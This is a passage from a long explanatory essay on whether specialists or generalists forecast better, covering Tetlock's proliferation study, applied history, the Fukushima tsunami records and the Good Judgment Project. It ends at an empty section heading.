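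On average, proliferation specialists overestimated the chance that a country would go nuclear by one percentage point, while generalists overestimated it by three. The researchers had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger, because doing so makes their work seem important. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% for generalists (37 of 83).

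The specialists predicted that a country would go nuclear more often than the generalists did, so they weren't avoiding false alarms by rarely raising the alarm. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, 8% of the specialists' forecasts were above 50%, compared with 5% of the generalists'. The specialists also missed fewer real cases, as only 2% of their forecasts below 50% were for countries that did go nuclear, compared with 4% of the generalists'.

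Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published a second analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, in reply to comments from three political scientists. It measured discrimination by the area under the curve. Suppose an official decides to act whenever a forecast reaches some threshold, such as 30%. A low threshold will catch most of the countries that go nuclear but also raise many false alarms, while a high one will raise few false alarms but miss many of those countries. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of real cases caught against the share of non-cases that set off an alarm. The area under it is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing.

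The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen forecast for a country that went nuclear is higher than a randomly chosen forecast for a country that did not, with ties counting as half. For five-year forecasts, the area was 0.98 for specialists and 0.93 for generalists. At 25 years, the longest range, it was 0.97 and 0.89, so specialists would put about 3 pairs in 100 in the wrong order and generalists about 11. The specialists' lead grew with the forecast range because the generalists got worse and the specialists hardly changed.

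This trend is less reliable than it looks, because only one of the countries, Pakistan, went nuclear within five years of a forecast. The five-year figures therefore depend on how 11 specialists and 23 generalists ranked Pakistan in 1997. The 25-year figures depend on three countries.

Specialists may also have led at long range because they were better at adding up risk over time. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over ten years is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and over 25 years it is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. Most people who gave a country at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised their later estimates too little. Tetlock and colleagues report that proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. But when they analysed both topics together, specialists were not significantly closer to it than generalists, so this skill can't explain much of the lead.

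### Pakistan, Iraq and Iran

The researchers published each group's average 25-year forecast for each country, and these averages give a better idea of what the specialists knew. Both groups saw Pakistan, Iraq and Iran as serious candidates to acquire nuclear weapons, but only Pakistan did.

| Country | Went nuclear | Specialists' forecast | Specialists' score | Generalists' forecast | Generalists' score |
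|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 0.084 | 51% | 0.240 |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 0.137 | 49% | 0.240 |
| Iran | No | 52% | 0.270 | 46% | 0.212 |
| Average | | | 0.164 | | 0.231 |

For Pakistan, the specialists' score is (0.71 − 1)² = 0.084 and the generalists' is (0.51 − 1)² = 0.240. The other scores are calculated the same way, with an outcome of 0 instead of 1. These scores are for each group's average forecast, which benefits from aggregation. Judging by the spread of individual forecasts, a typical specialist scored about 0.23 on these three countries and a typical generalist about 0.29.

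The generalists knew which countries to worry about, but their forecasts for the three lay within five points of each other, so they did not distinguish Pakistan, which would soon test a bomb, from Iraq and Iran, which would not. The specialists put Pakistan 34 points above Iraq. They were further from the truth than the generalists on Iran, where they thought a bomb slightly more likely than not. If Iran had built and tested one in time, the specialists' average score on these three countries would have improved to 0.150, and the generalists' would have worsened to 0.257.

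Tetlock and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment to the full set of forecasts, and counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the specialists' advantage. Adding a hypothetical arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya followed Iran reduced the advantage but did not eliminate it. In their later reply, they thought the advantage would quickly disappear if the arms race spread further.

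The specialists kept their lead when the researchers set aside arguably easy cases, such as ruling out Sweden and Brazil, and looked only at the countries that did go nuclear. They also kept it when the researchers added Iran, and then Iraq, Syria and Libya.

### Borders and secession

Knowing about civil wars and border disputes gave forecasters no such advantage. The border specialists had an average Brier score of 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The area under the curve fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25 years for both groups. Brier scores worsened about two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation.

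The overall result was the same when the researchers drew random panels of equal size from each group and averaged their forecasts. Specialist panels did better on proliferation, while generalist panels did very slightly better on borders.

The label "specialist" may have meant less on border questions. These ranged from Quebec and Kurdistan to the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and Tetlock and colleagues ask how many people could claim to know the politics of so many places. An expert on the break-up of Yugoslavia counted as a border specialist when forecasting Sudan, although she was closer to a dilettante there. Proliferation specialists also had to judge many countries, but more of what they knew applied to all of them. The study therefore can't show how well a scholar of Sudan would have forecast the fate of Sudan's borders.

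### Why specialists had an edge on only one topic

Daniel Treisman, a political scientist who commented on the study, attributed the results to causal regularity, meaning how consistently the same causes lead to the same kind of outcome. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise his view, expertise is most useful when causes are moderately regular. If they are very regular, even outsiders can see what will happen, and if they are too irregular, nobody can. Proliferation falls in between, because a country needs certain materials, skills and motives before it can build a bomb, and a specialist can list them. Borders change for too many different reasons for specialists to have the same advantage.

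Regular causes can even make the distant future easier to predict than the near future. *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) found that richer countries are more likely to become democratic, but mostly over 10 to 20 years. Higher income tends to bring democracy only after the dictator leaves office, and in the short run faster growth helps him stay. In another paper, Treisman suggests that economic crises and military defeats can also trigger a transition to democracy. A forecaster who knows how rich a dictatorship is may therefore have a good idea of whether it will be a democracy in 20 years but little idea of what will happen next year.

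The proliferation result fits only one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. The causes may have been regular, but feedback was slow and scarce, since decades can pass between one new nuclear power and the next. The specialists can hardly have learned to recognise future nuclear powers the way nurses learn to recognise sick babies. They seem more likely to have reasoned from explicit knowledge of weapons programmes, alliances and sanctions. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and people who can work out an answer from known causes may need less practice.

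Treisman's explanation is plausible, but he gave it after seeing the results, when it was easy to say that proliferation had more regular causes. A proper test would have people rate how regular the causes are in several fields before comparing forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues propose another test, for forecasts running from 2024 to 2049. They would give generalists a checklist of questions, such as whether a country has the means to build a bomb and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. If Treisman is right, the checklist should help a lot with proliferation and much less with borders. The test would also show whether an organisation needs specialists to make the forecasts or only to write the checklist.

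Paul Poast, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, attributes the difference to the technical difficulty of nuclear weapons. His *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* argues that a well-informed outsider reading news about Iran's nuclear programme would miss or misinterpret important details, and that outsiders overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. Border disputes demand less technical knowledge. Technical difficulty can explain the generalists' false alarms, but not their forecasts about India, which had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Forecasters had to judge whether India would openly declare itself a nuclear power, which is a political question. In 1988 the specialists gave this a 75% chance of happening within 25 years, and the generalists gave it 54%.

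The third commentator, Etel Solingen, suspected that the generalists were relying on a popular theory, neorealism. Neorealists believe that states have to protect themselves because no world government will do it for them. They reason that a state with nuclear-armed enemies will eventually stop trusting its allies and build its own bomb if it can. They would therefore expect many more nuclear powers than the nine that existed in 2023. Solingen studies what keeps states from building a bomb, such as leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment. In her chapter *Nuclear proliferation*, she is cautious about whether any single theory can predict who will build one.

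To test Solingen's idea, Tetlock and colleagues chose eight countries that neorealists would expect to acquire nuclear weapons but that did not. Generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists for six of them. For example, generalists gave Taiwan 7% and Saudi Arabia 14%, while specialists gave them 1% and 6%. The exceptions were Germany, where the two groups were almost level, and Iran. The researchers saw these results as support for her idea.

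Their figures for the remaining candidates weaken that conclusion. The generalists' forecasts were about four percentage points higher than the specialists' for the eight countries. They were also four points higher (8% against 4%) for the other 12 candidates that did not go nuclear, which neorealists had less reason to suspect. If a neorealist theory had misled the generalists, the gap should have been larger for the eight. A simpler explanation is that the generalists knew less about each country and hedged. This would also explain why their forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea were about 20 points lower than the specialists'.

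Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the better forecasters of nuclear proliferation were more likely to be foxes than neorealist hedgehogs. These forecasters had weighed pressures to build a bomb against domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military force. One wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. This forecaster worried most about South Asia, expecting nationalism to outweigh sanctions there, and was unsure about the Middle East. The forecaster also expected North Korea to need 5 to 10 more years, and it tested its first bomb nine years later.

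That is how a fox reasons, and it agrees with the finding in Tetlock's main study that knowledge of a field helped foxes. But the researchers only inferred thinking style in this sample, from the pattern of forecasts and a few written explanations. They can't say whether the specialists did well because they were foxes or because they knew more about nuclear weapons.

### Weaknesses of the study

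The samples were tiny. Only four specialists answered in 1988, and the specialists' forecast for India came entirely from them because India was not on the 1997 list. The statistical tests also overstate the evidence. A comparison of the two groups' scores on 126 proliferation questions found a difference that would almost never arise by chance, but those questions covered only 23 candidates, each at three time horizons and often in both years. Anyone who was right about North Korea at 10 years in the 1997 round was likely to be right at 25 years too, so these were hardly separate successes. For borders, a comparison of 9 specialists with 25 generalists could easily have missed a modest difference.

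The researchers chose slow-moving topics on which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years, and they admit that this made them more likely to find some skill. Their results therefore don't show that specialists can forecast faster-moving events, such as recessions, equally far ahead. They also note that specialists appear more skilled when compared with less knowledgeable people. The generalists in this study were strong competition, so the proliferation specialists would probably have beaten ordinary members of the public by more.

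Participants could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers told them to round down to zero if an event seemed closer to impossible than to 10%, and 65% of answers were zero. The rounding made little difference to Brier scores, but an answer of zero could mean a 4% chance or one in a million.

Poast objects to scoring simple yes-or-no forecasts, because good theories predict that something will happen if certain conditions hold. In 1990, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to the violence of its past. Western and Central Europe's main powers did not go back to war, but Mearsheimer had assumed that NATO would dissolve, and it expanded instead. Poast therefore considers the forecast quite accurate, which is generous, since nobody can know what would have happened without NATO. But he is right that officials need to know more than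 a probability. Tetlock and colleagues agree that a government would find a forecast of a 30% chance of an Iranian bomb much less useful than an estimate of how sanctions or military threats would change that chance. Specialists may be better at providing such estimates, but this study did not test that.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997, the same 34 people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave it 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the generalists gave 13% and 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists got the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06.

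This is much weaker evidence of skill than the specialists' results on proliferation, where they had to distinguish countries that acquired nuclear weapons from those that did not. No nuclear war occurred, so anyone who gave it a lower probability was bound to score better, and a person who had said it was impossible would have beaten both groups. For the same reason, it proves little that people who thought nuclear deterrence was robust scored better than those who thought it was fragile.

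Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists if there had been a war, whether early or late. If it had come by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. If it had come between 2007 and 2022, the scores would have been 0.40 and 0.37, because both groups' ten-year forecasts would still have counted as good. A logarithmic score would have penalized the specialists more heavily for an early war, at 3.21 against 2.63 for the generalists, and the researchers recommend using one when the aim is to avoid underestimating catastrophes.

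Nobody can tell whether the specialists' 11% was closer to the true risk than the generalists' 18%, because the world may have been fairly safe or may have been lucky. The two groups disagreed much less about longer periods. The specialists put the chance of nuclear war at 29% within 50 years and 40% within a century, while the generalists put it at 30% and 42%.

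## The case for historical breadth: noticing problems before they are obvious

Tetlock chose the questions that people in his studies answered, such as how likely Pakistan was to go nuclear. Advocates of historical breadth think much of the skill of foresight lies in noticing that there is a question to ask, before anyone estimates an answer.

### Raising questions and answering them

In the tournament that produced the superforecasters, the intelligence agencies wrote the questions at first, and a team of political scientists took over in the third year. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, admitted that the tournament had not explicitly rewarded anyone for coming up with good questions. He added that researchers know much less about measuring the quality of a question than about measuring the accuracy of an answer.

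He also described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Officials want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but nobody can score a forecast about that. Tournament questions have to be more specific, such as whether Chinese and Philippine ships will clash at a particular shoal by a particular date. CSET's *Future Indices* quotes Tetlock and two colleagues as writing that such precision "precludes asking 'big' questions".

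In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner recall telling the futurist Paul Saffo about a tournament question on whether North Korea would try to launch a multistage rocket by September 2013. Saffo found it trivial and said the more fundamental question was how it would all turn out. Tetlock and Gardner call people who are good at raising important questions "superquestioners", and give the columnist Thomas Friedman as an example. They say that nobody knows whether superforecasters could out-predict Friedman, and that superquestioners and superforecasters have complementary strengths (the passage appears in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*). They also suspect that superquestioners are often like hedgehogs, because incisive questions seem to come from people confident that they understand what drives events. If so, the people who notice problems first may be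 narrower thinkers than the people who forecast them best. But this is only a hunch, since nobody has measured how well superquestioners perform.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a good example of a case where asking the right question mattered more than most of the answers. One participant in Tetlock's class suggested that forecasters could have changed the debate if someone had asked them how much influence Iran would gain from Saddam Hussein's fall. Tetlock replied that some prominent political scientists had said before the war that Iran would gain influence. The question was obvious to them because they knew that Saddam's Iraq held Iran in check. They were specialists in international relations, so the example supports the case for subject knowledge at least as much as the case for breadth.

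Researchers have begun to measure the quality of questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking what would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, then asked eight skilled forecasters how much each question's outcome would shift their own estimates.

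A question is informative on this measure if the expected shift is large. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 10%. One question is equally likely to move her to 5% or 15%, so she expects to move by five points. Another concerns an event with a 1% chance of happening. If it happens, she would move to 60%, and if it doesn't, to about 9.5%, so she expects to move by only one point. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the interview questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

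That suggests that asking knowledgeable people what would change their minds produces better questions than letting a crowd pick its favourites, but the sample was tiny and the forecasters were judging their own future reactions. Most of the people interviewed were specialists, and the study did not test whether historians or other broadly read people would have written better questions.

### What the advocates of history propose

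The classic argument for using history in government is *Thinking in Time* (1986) by Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, and the historian Ernest May. They thought officials facing a crisis were too quick to ask what to do, and backed their answers with whichever past event they happened to remember. One of their remedies, the Goldberg Rule, is for planners to ask "What's the story?" before they ask what the problem is, because they will learn from the story what the problem really is.

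*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes several of Neustadt and May's other methods. Officials should list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they should write down how the two situations are alike and how they differ. They should also trace the issue as far back as they can on a timeline, find out which events shaped the people they are dealing with, and put odds on the outcomes they expect. According to Honest History's *Neustadt, Richard E & Ernest R May*, the last chapter of their book stresses both that the past has predictive value and that the present departs from the past.

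Neustadt and May's best success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared an air strike on Cuba with Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped persuade him not to launch one. They dropped less useful parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. Kennedy had also recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about how Europe stumbled into war in 1914. Donato warns against crediting history alone with the peaceful outcome. History also helped Kennedy judge how to respond to missiles that spy planes had already found, which is different from foreseeing the danger.

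Graham Allison, a political scientist, and Niall Ferguson, a historian, argue in the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* (2016) that American leaders know alarmingly little about other countries' pasts or their own, a problem they call a "history deficit". They say that President Bush did not seem to appreciate in 2003 that Saddam's regime depended on Iraq's Sunni minority, and that President Obama's officials did not see how Russia would react to Ukraine's ties with the European Union. They proposed a White House Council of Historical Advisers, modelled on the Council of Economic Advisers. A president might ask it whether a threat is unprecedented, how China's leader understands his country's history, or what unlikely upheavals might lie ahead.

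They gave five examples of such upheavals:

- the Islamic State getting a nuclear weapon
- a clash between Chinese and Japanese forces
- the fall of the Saudi royal family
- the break-up of the European Union
- a Russian invasion of a Baltic state

None of these happened in the next eight years, which is not a serious failing, since the list was of unlikely events. But it omitted a pandemic and a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, both of which did happen. Historical training evidently does not make it easy to predict which upheaval will come next.

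The historians Jo Guldi and David Armitage put part of the blame on their own profession. In *The History Manifesto* (2014), they complained that historians had narrowed their work to ever shorter periods and left long-term questions to economists and others. They wrote that the average American doctoral dissertation in history covered about 75 years in 1900 and closer to 30 by the 1970s. Deborah Cohen and Peter Mandler replied in 2015 that Guldi and Armitage had misread the evidence and that historians had been widening their scope for decades. Crowcroft (2019), in *Still the One and Only School of Statesmanship*, shares the complaint about "ever-narrower specialisms". If that complaint is even partly true, a council of eminent historians might consist of specialists who each have only an amateur's knowledge of most matters a president would raise.

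The case for historical breadth therefore depends on how knowledge of the past is supposed to help. Advocates suggest several ways, some of which require more breadth than others.

### Rare events and long records

A longer record is more likely to contain a rare event. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance of no such flood in 30 years is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so most people who rely on 30 years of experience will never have seen one. The chance of no such flood in 500 years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

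The calculation also shows that an empty record should give little comfort. If the yearly risk were 10%, 30 years would pass without a flood about 4% of the time. The last column of the table gives the highest yearly risk that would leave a record empty at least 5% of the time, a common cut-off for calling a risk compatible with the evidence.

| Length of record | Chance that it is empty if the yearly risk is 1% | Highest yearly risk compatible with an empty record |
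|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 74% | 9.5% |
| 100 years | 37% | 3% |
| 500 years | 0.7% | 0.6% |

A long record can lower an estimate as well as raise it. The other 26% of people with 30 years of experience have seen at least one flood. If they divide floods by years, they will put the annual risk at 3.3% or more, at least three times the true figure. Someone who knows of five floods in 500 years would put it at 1%.

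All this assumes the risk has stayed the same. Suppose it was 2% a year for 400 years, until engineers built a dam that has kept it at 0.2% for the last 100. The 500-year average would be about 1.6%, eight times the present risk, so the last 100 years would be a better guide than all 500. Some dangers have no earlier record at all. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes how American planners in the 1950s found that they could learn little about nuclear war from earlier wars. Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, responded by inventing scenarios to serve as "artificial 'case histories'".

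The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows how much a short record can leave out. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned the plant in the 1960s, its engineers allowed for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the level at a nearby port after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. But a Japanese court chronicle describes how, after an earthquake in 869, the sea flooded the plain near Sendai, about 100 kilometres north of the site, and drowned around a thousand people. Geologists later found sand this tsunami had carried inland, with traces of earlier ones below it. In 2001, Koji Minoura and colleagues estimated that such tsunamis came every 800 to 1,100 years and warned that the chance of another was high. At a steady rate of one every 950 years, the chance of one during a plant's 40-year life would be about 4%.

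In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked a government panel reviewing the safety of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant why its operator, TEPCO, had left the tsunami of 869 out of its assessment. TEPCO had still not strengthened the plant's defences enough by March 2011, when a tsunami flooded parts of the site to about 15 metres above sea level and three reactors melted down.

Knowing about 869 might not have been enough to prevent this. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers had estimated that a repeat would reach about 9 metres at the plant, whose main buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. A second calculation that year gave 15.7 metres. It followed from a judgement by a government earthquake committee in 2002 that the kind of earthquake behind a disastrous tsunami further north in 1896 could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench. The committee counted three such earthquakes in 400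 years, which gives a chance of about 20% that another would occur somewhere along the trench within 30 years:

1 − e^(−30 × 3/400) ≈ 0.20

The best warning combined old records with a geological argument about where such an earthquake could happen. It came from specialists who knew the distant past of one coast very well. The case is strong evidence that long records are useful, but it does not show that knowing the history of many countries would have helped.

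### More cases to compare

Breadth matters more when one place has too few examples. Fifty countries observed for ten years provide 500 country-years, as many as one country observed for five centuries. Pooling countries works only if they are similar enough to compare, and it works less well if crises spread between them, because 20 banking crises with a single cause are closer to one observation than to 20.

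Someone who knows more cases can also choose a better reference class. Tetlock and Gardner write that superforecasters search creatively for comparisons even when an event seems unique. Before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, superforecasters mostly put the chance of a vote to leave at about 15%, although the polls were fairly close. Tetlock thinks it helped them to know that voters tend to become more cautious just before such a decision, as Quebec's voters had.

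A single analogy can be persuasive but misleading, and a second one often shows why. May compared China's rise with that of two powers that challenged Britain around 1900. Britain went to war with Germany but made a friend of the United States by giving way in one dispute after another. An official who knew only the German case might think war with a rising power close to inevitable. Allison and Ferguson cite a larger set. A Harvard team found 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

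That gives a base rate of 75%, but the figure is hard to use because it doesn't indicate when a war would come and depends on which rivalries the team chose to count. One of the two authors also compared the present with 1914 and listed seven similarities and seven differences. He concluded that a war between the United States and China within a decade was more likely than he had thought, but still unlikely. Their other examples are also hard to use. They found 50 earlier groups, including the Bolsheviks, that resembled the Islamic State in being brutal, fanatical and driven by a purpose. Which of these are the best guide depends on whether one thinks the Islamic State's revolutionary politics or its religious beliefs matter more.

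People may also know enough cases and still not use them together. In Tetlock's class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod described how President Carter's advisers debated whether to send soldiers to rescue American hostages in Iran. Over several months they mentioned about eight earlier hostage crises, some of which ended in rescue and others in negotiated release. Almost every adviser argued from a case he had experienced himself. One had been in Israel during the successful raid on Entebbe, and another had worked on the *Pueblo* affair, in which North Korea eventually released an American crew after negotiations. Axelrod tried coding all the cases by features such as the number of hostages and who controlled the territory, which would have produced a rough estimate of success, but none of the advisers had done this.

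### Problems that recur

Crowcroft argues that most political and strategic problems have come up countless times before, and that people who do not know this are too quick to call a crisis unprecedented. Knowing history can also prevent false alarms. Allison and Ferguson point out that many Americans believed in the late 1950s and 1960s that the Soviet Union was overtaking them, and in the 1980s that Japan was. Anyone who remembers both episodes will be slower to believe the next prediction of American decline, though it might still be right.

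Financial crises are probably the best-documented example of a recurring problem. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff spent about a decade assembling data on 350 crises from eight centuries. They called the resulting book *This Time Is Different*, after the excuse people make before each crash. In early 2008, months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, they compared the United States with rich countries in the run-up to 18 banking crises since the Second World War. American house prices, share prices and foreign borrowing had risen much as they had in those countries.

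However, the market for risky American mortgages had already broken down in the summer of 2007, so others had noticed the trouble before Reinhart and Rogoff warned how bad it might become. Their comparison needed data from other countries, because the United States had not had a general banking collapse since the 1930s. It did not need eight centuries of data, since all 18 crises had happened within living memory.

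Reinhart and Rogoff made their best-known forecasts after the crash. Allison and Ferguson recount that in late 2008 and early 2009 the pair told Congress and newspaper readers that recessions caused by financial crises last much longer than ordinary ones. They thought American growth might be stunted for another five to seven years, while others expected a quick recovery. American unemployment took until late 2015 to return to 5%, its level when the recession began. The forecast was good, but it can't be scored because they said only that growth "might" be stunted.

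Ben Bernanke, the head of the US central bank, was a leading scholar of the Great Depression. His knowledge of the past helped him once the panic of 2008 had started. He recognised that the crisis resembled the bank panics of the 19th century and responded with huge emergency lending, which Allison and Ferguson present as a triumph of applied history. But that knowledge had not helped him notice the panic coming. In May 2007 he had said that trouble in risky mortgages would probably have only a limited effect on the wider housing market.

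People can also recognise a pattern that isn't there. Axelrod notes that in early 1950 the American government left South Korea outside the line it had promised to defend. When North Korea invaded a few months later, President Truman thought of how Britain and France had given in to Hitler at Munich in 1938, and he quickly decided to fight. Kahneman thought Truman might have been right. But members of the Bush administration drew on the same period when they likened Saddam Hussein to the Axis leaders, and Allison and Ferguson consider that a terrible analogy. May advised people to consult a historian if they could not list at least three similarities and three differences between the past and present cases. Historians may disagree too, since there is rarely a single accepted interpretation of the past (FPRI, 2016).

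### How surprised people were before

Finally, studying history should make historians less willing to assume that the present will continue, which is a matter of attitude more than information. In 1913, many intelligent Europeans thought a general war unthinkable, partly because Britain and Germany traded so much with each other. Allison and Ferguson argue that historians learn from such episodes that people often dismiss an event as implausible beforehand and call it inevitable afterwards.

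There is some evidence that people living through events are poor judges of which ones matter. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a statistical analysis of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that American diplomats, who were specialists with excellent access, were often bad at estimating the historical importance of what they were reporting. Scoblic and Tetlock also think that policymakers tend to expect future dangers to resemble recent ones, which suggests that knowing only a little recent history can be a handicap.

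But expecting upheaval more readily would make most people's forecasts less accurate. The specialists in Tetlock's first study already gave too much probability to change, and in the last year of the later tournament about 70% of questions ended with the status quo intact. A historian who doubts continuity may therefore raise a question that everyone else has missed and then overestimate the probability of change. Researchers have used other methods to test whether knowing history improves accuracy overall.

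John Maynard Keynes is the usual example of someone who saw past the assumptions of his time. He had represented the British Treasury at the Paris peace conference, and resigned in protest at the terms the Allies were imposing on Germany. He began *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) by arguing that Europeans had got used to a prosperity that was unusual and fragile. He warned that the treaty did nothing to make good neighbours of the defeated powers or to stabilise Europe's new states. Poast quotes his conclusion that "great privation and great risks to society have become unavoidable" and calls the book perhaps the classic example of an accurate long-term prediction.

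Tetlock and colleagues accept that Keynes identified real dangers, but they argue that nobody in 1919 could have foreseen the rise of the Nazi Party or the appeasement that let Germany rearm. They add that many critics of the treaty may later have been keen to appease Hitler. If so, Keynes's readers could have accepted his warning and still drawn the wrong lesson from it in the 1930s.

Some of his more specific predictions also failed. The French economist Étienne Mantoux pointed out in a 1946 book that Keynes had expected Europe's iron output to fall, but that by 1929 it was higher than before the war. Keynes was right that the settlement was dangerous, and noticing that was valuable, but it would not have given him a good Brier score on questions about what would happen next.

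### Counting the false alarms

The main objection to the case for historical breadth is that its advocates choose their examples after the outcomes are known. Keynes, Okamura, and Reinhart and Rogoff are famous partly because disaster followed their warnings. Allison and Ferguson mention an unnamed historian of the British Empire who anticipated Iraq's seizure of Kuwait's oil fields two years before it happened, but they don't say what else this person anticipated. Poast makes a similar point about Keynes, saying that for every prediction that accurate there are many that were "way off". He gives long-range population forecasts as an example of how hard the task is even with plenty of data.

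Luck alone will make some forecasters look skilled. Suppose that each of 200 commentators has a 10% chance of predicting a crash in any given year, purely at random. When a crash comes, about 20 of them will have predicted it. If journalists publish admiring interviews with those 20 after each crash, the public will conclude that some people can see crashes coming. A given commentator has only a one in a thousand chance of predicting three crashes in a row by luck, so a long series of correct warnings would be much better evidence of skill, provided that the same person had not also issued warnings in all the quiet years.

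Ferguson has also raised a false alarm. In November 2010 he signed an open letter urging Bernanke to reconsider a new round of quantitative easing, in which the central bank creates money to buy bonds. The letter warned that the plan risked inflation and a debased currency. Inflation stayed near or below 2% for most of the next decade, and the manifesto Ferguson co-wrote in 2016 praised quantitative easing as part of a response inspired by history. Tetlock and Gardner use the letter to show how hard such warnings are to judge. The signatories gave no date or figure for inflation, so they could always say it was still coming.

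The American swine flu scare of 1976 was a false alarm in which experts on both sides argued from history. According to Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, scientists examining soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey found a virus similar to the one then believed to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it. Most of the experts the government consulted thought it might start another pandemic. One who thought this unlikely said that new influenzas strike suddenly in the first group they reach, as Asian flu had done among schoolchildren in the 1950s. The government set out to vaccinate every American. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, report that more than 40 million people received the vaccine, which had unforeseen side effects, and that the disease never reappeared.

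Heeding a false alarm can be the right decision. If a precaution costs one hundredth as much as the disaster it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. If the chance is 2%, about 49 out of 50 warnings will be false alarms, but heeding all 50 is still the right policy. A historian who draws attention to many such dangers could be very useful even if almost none of them occur, as long as the precautions are cheap and she does not claim that each danger is likely. Anyone counting hits and false alarms has to take these costs into account.

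It also helps to decide in advance what evidence would justify calling off an alarm. During the swine flu debate, the public health expert Russell Alexander asked what evidence would make the government change its plans. Neustadt, who had investigated the affair, later included "Alexander's question" among the methods in *Thinking in Time*. President Ford's advisers had told him that a pandemic was possible, but not how probable it was. A pandemic was still possible in the summer, after months without an outbreak, so he had no grounds to reconsider.

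## Whether selected forecasters beat professionals on politics and disease

Forecasting tournaments make it easier to tell skill from luck, because everyone answers the same questions and the organisers count misses as well as hits. The best-known claim in favour of generalists comes from the largest tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The claim is that talented amateur forecasters beat American intelligence analysts by 30%, although the analysts could read secret information. The figure comes from a real result, but much of the margin probably came from the way researchers combined the amateurs' forecasts.

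### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for the tournament to find better ways of collecting and combining forecasts. The tournament had five competing teams and more than a million forecasts (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

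According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a paper by Tetlock's team, the questions ranged from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, analysed the project's data on 303 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The answers came from 9,480 people, and the project's forecasts ranged from one day to 549 days ahead.

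IARPA scored each team's forecast on every day that a question was open, so reacting quickly to news improved a team's score. If a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens, a forecaster who moves from 50% to 90% after 20 days gets an average Brier score of about 0.06, while one who makes the same move after 60 days gets a worse score of about 0.15. The scores therefore reflected diligence as well as insight, which matters when comparing the tournament's volunteers with professionals who had other work to do.

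The project trained volunteers to use base rates and avoid common biases, and it put many of them in teams. At the end of each year, it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and had them work together in elite teams. If 5,000 volunteers had all been equally skilled, the top 100 would have been there by luck, and their scores would have fallen back to the average the following year. The superforecasters' scores improved instead, so luck alone can't explain why they were selected. Working with other good forecasters may explain some of the improvement.

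Selecting people this way also produces better crowds. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2024) compared small crowds of elite forecasters with larger crowds of less accurate ones. The elite crowds did better both in prediction markets, where people bet on events, and in polls that asked for probabilities.

The project won the tournament easily. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a project member as saying the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say the project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other four teams. But those teams had also recruited forecasters and designed formulas, so beating them did not show that the project could beat specialists.

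### Where the 30% came from

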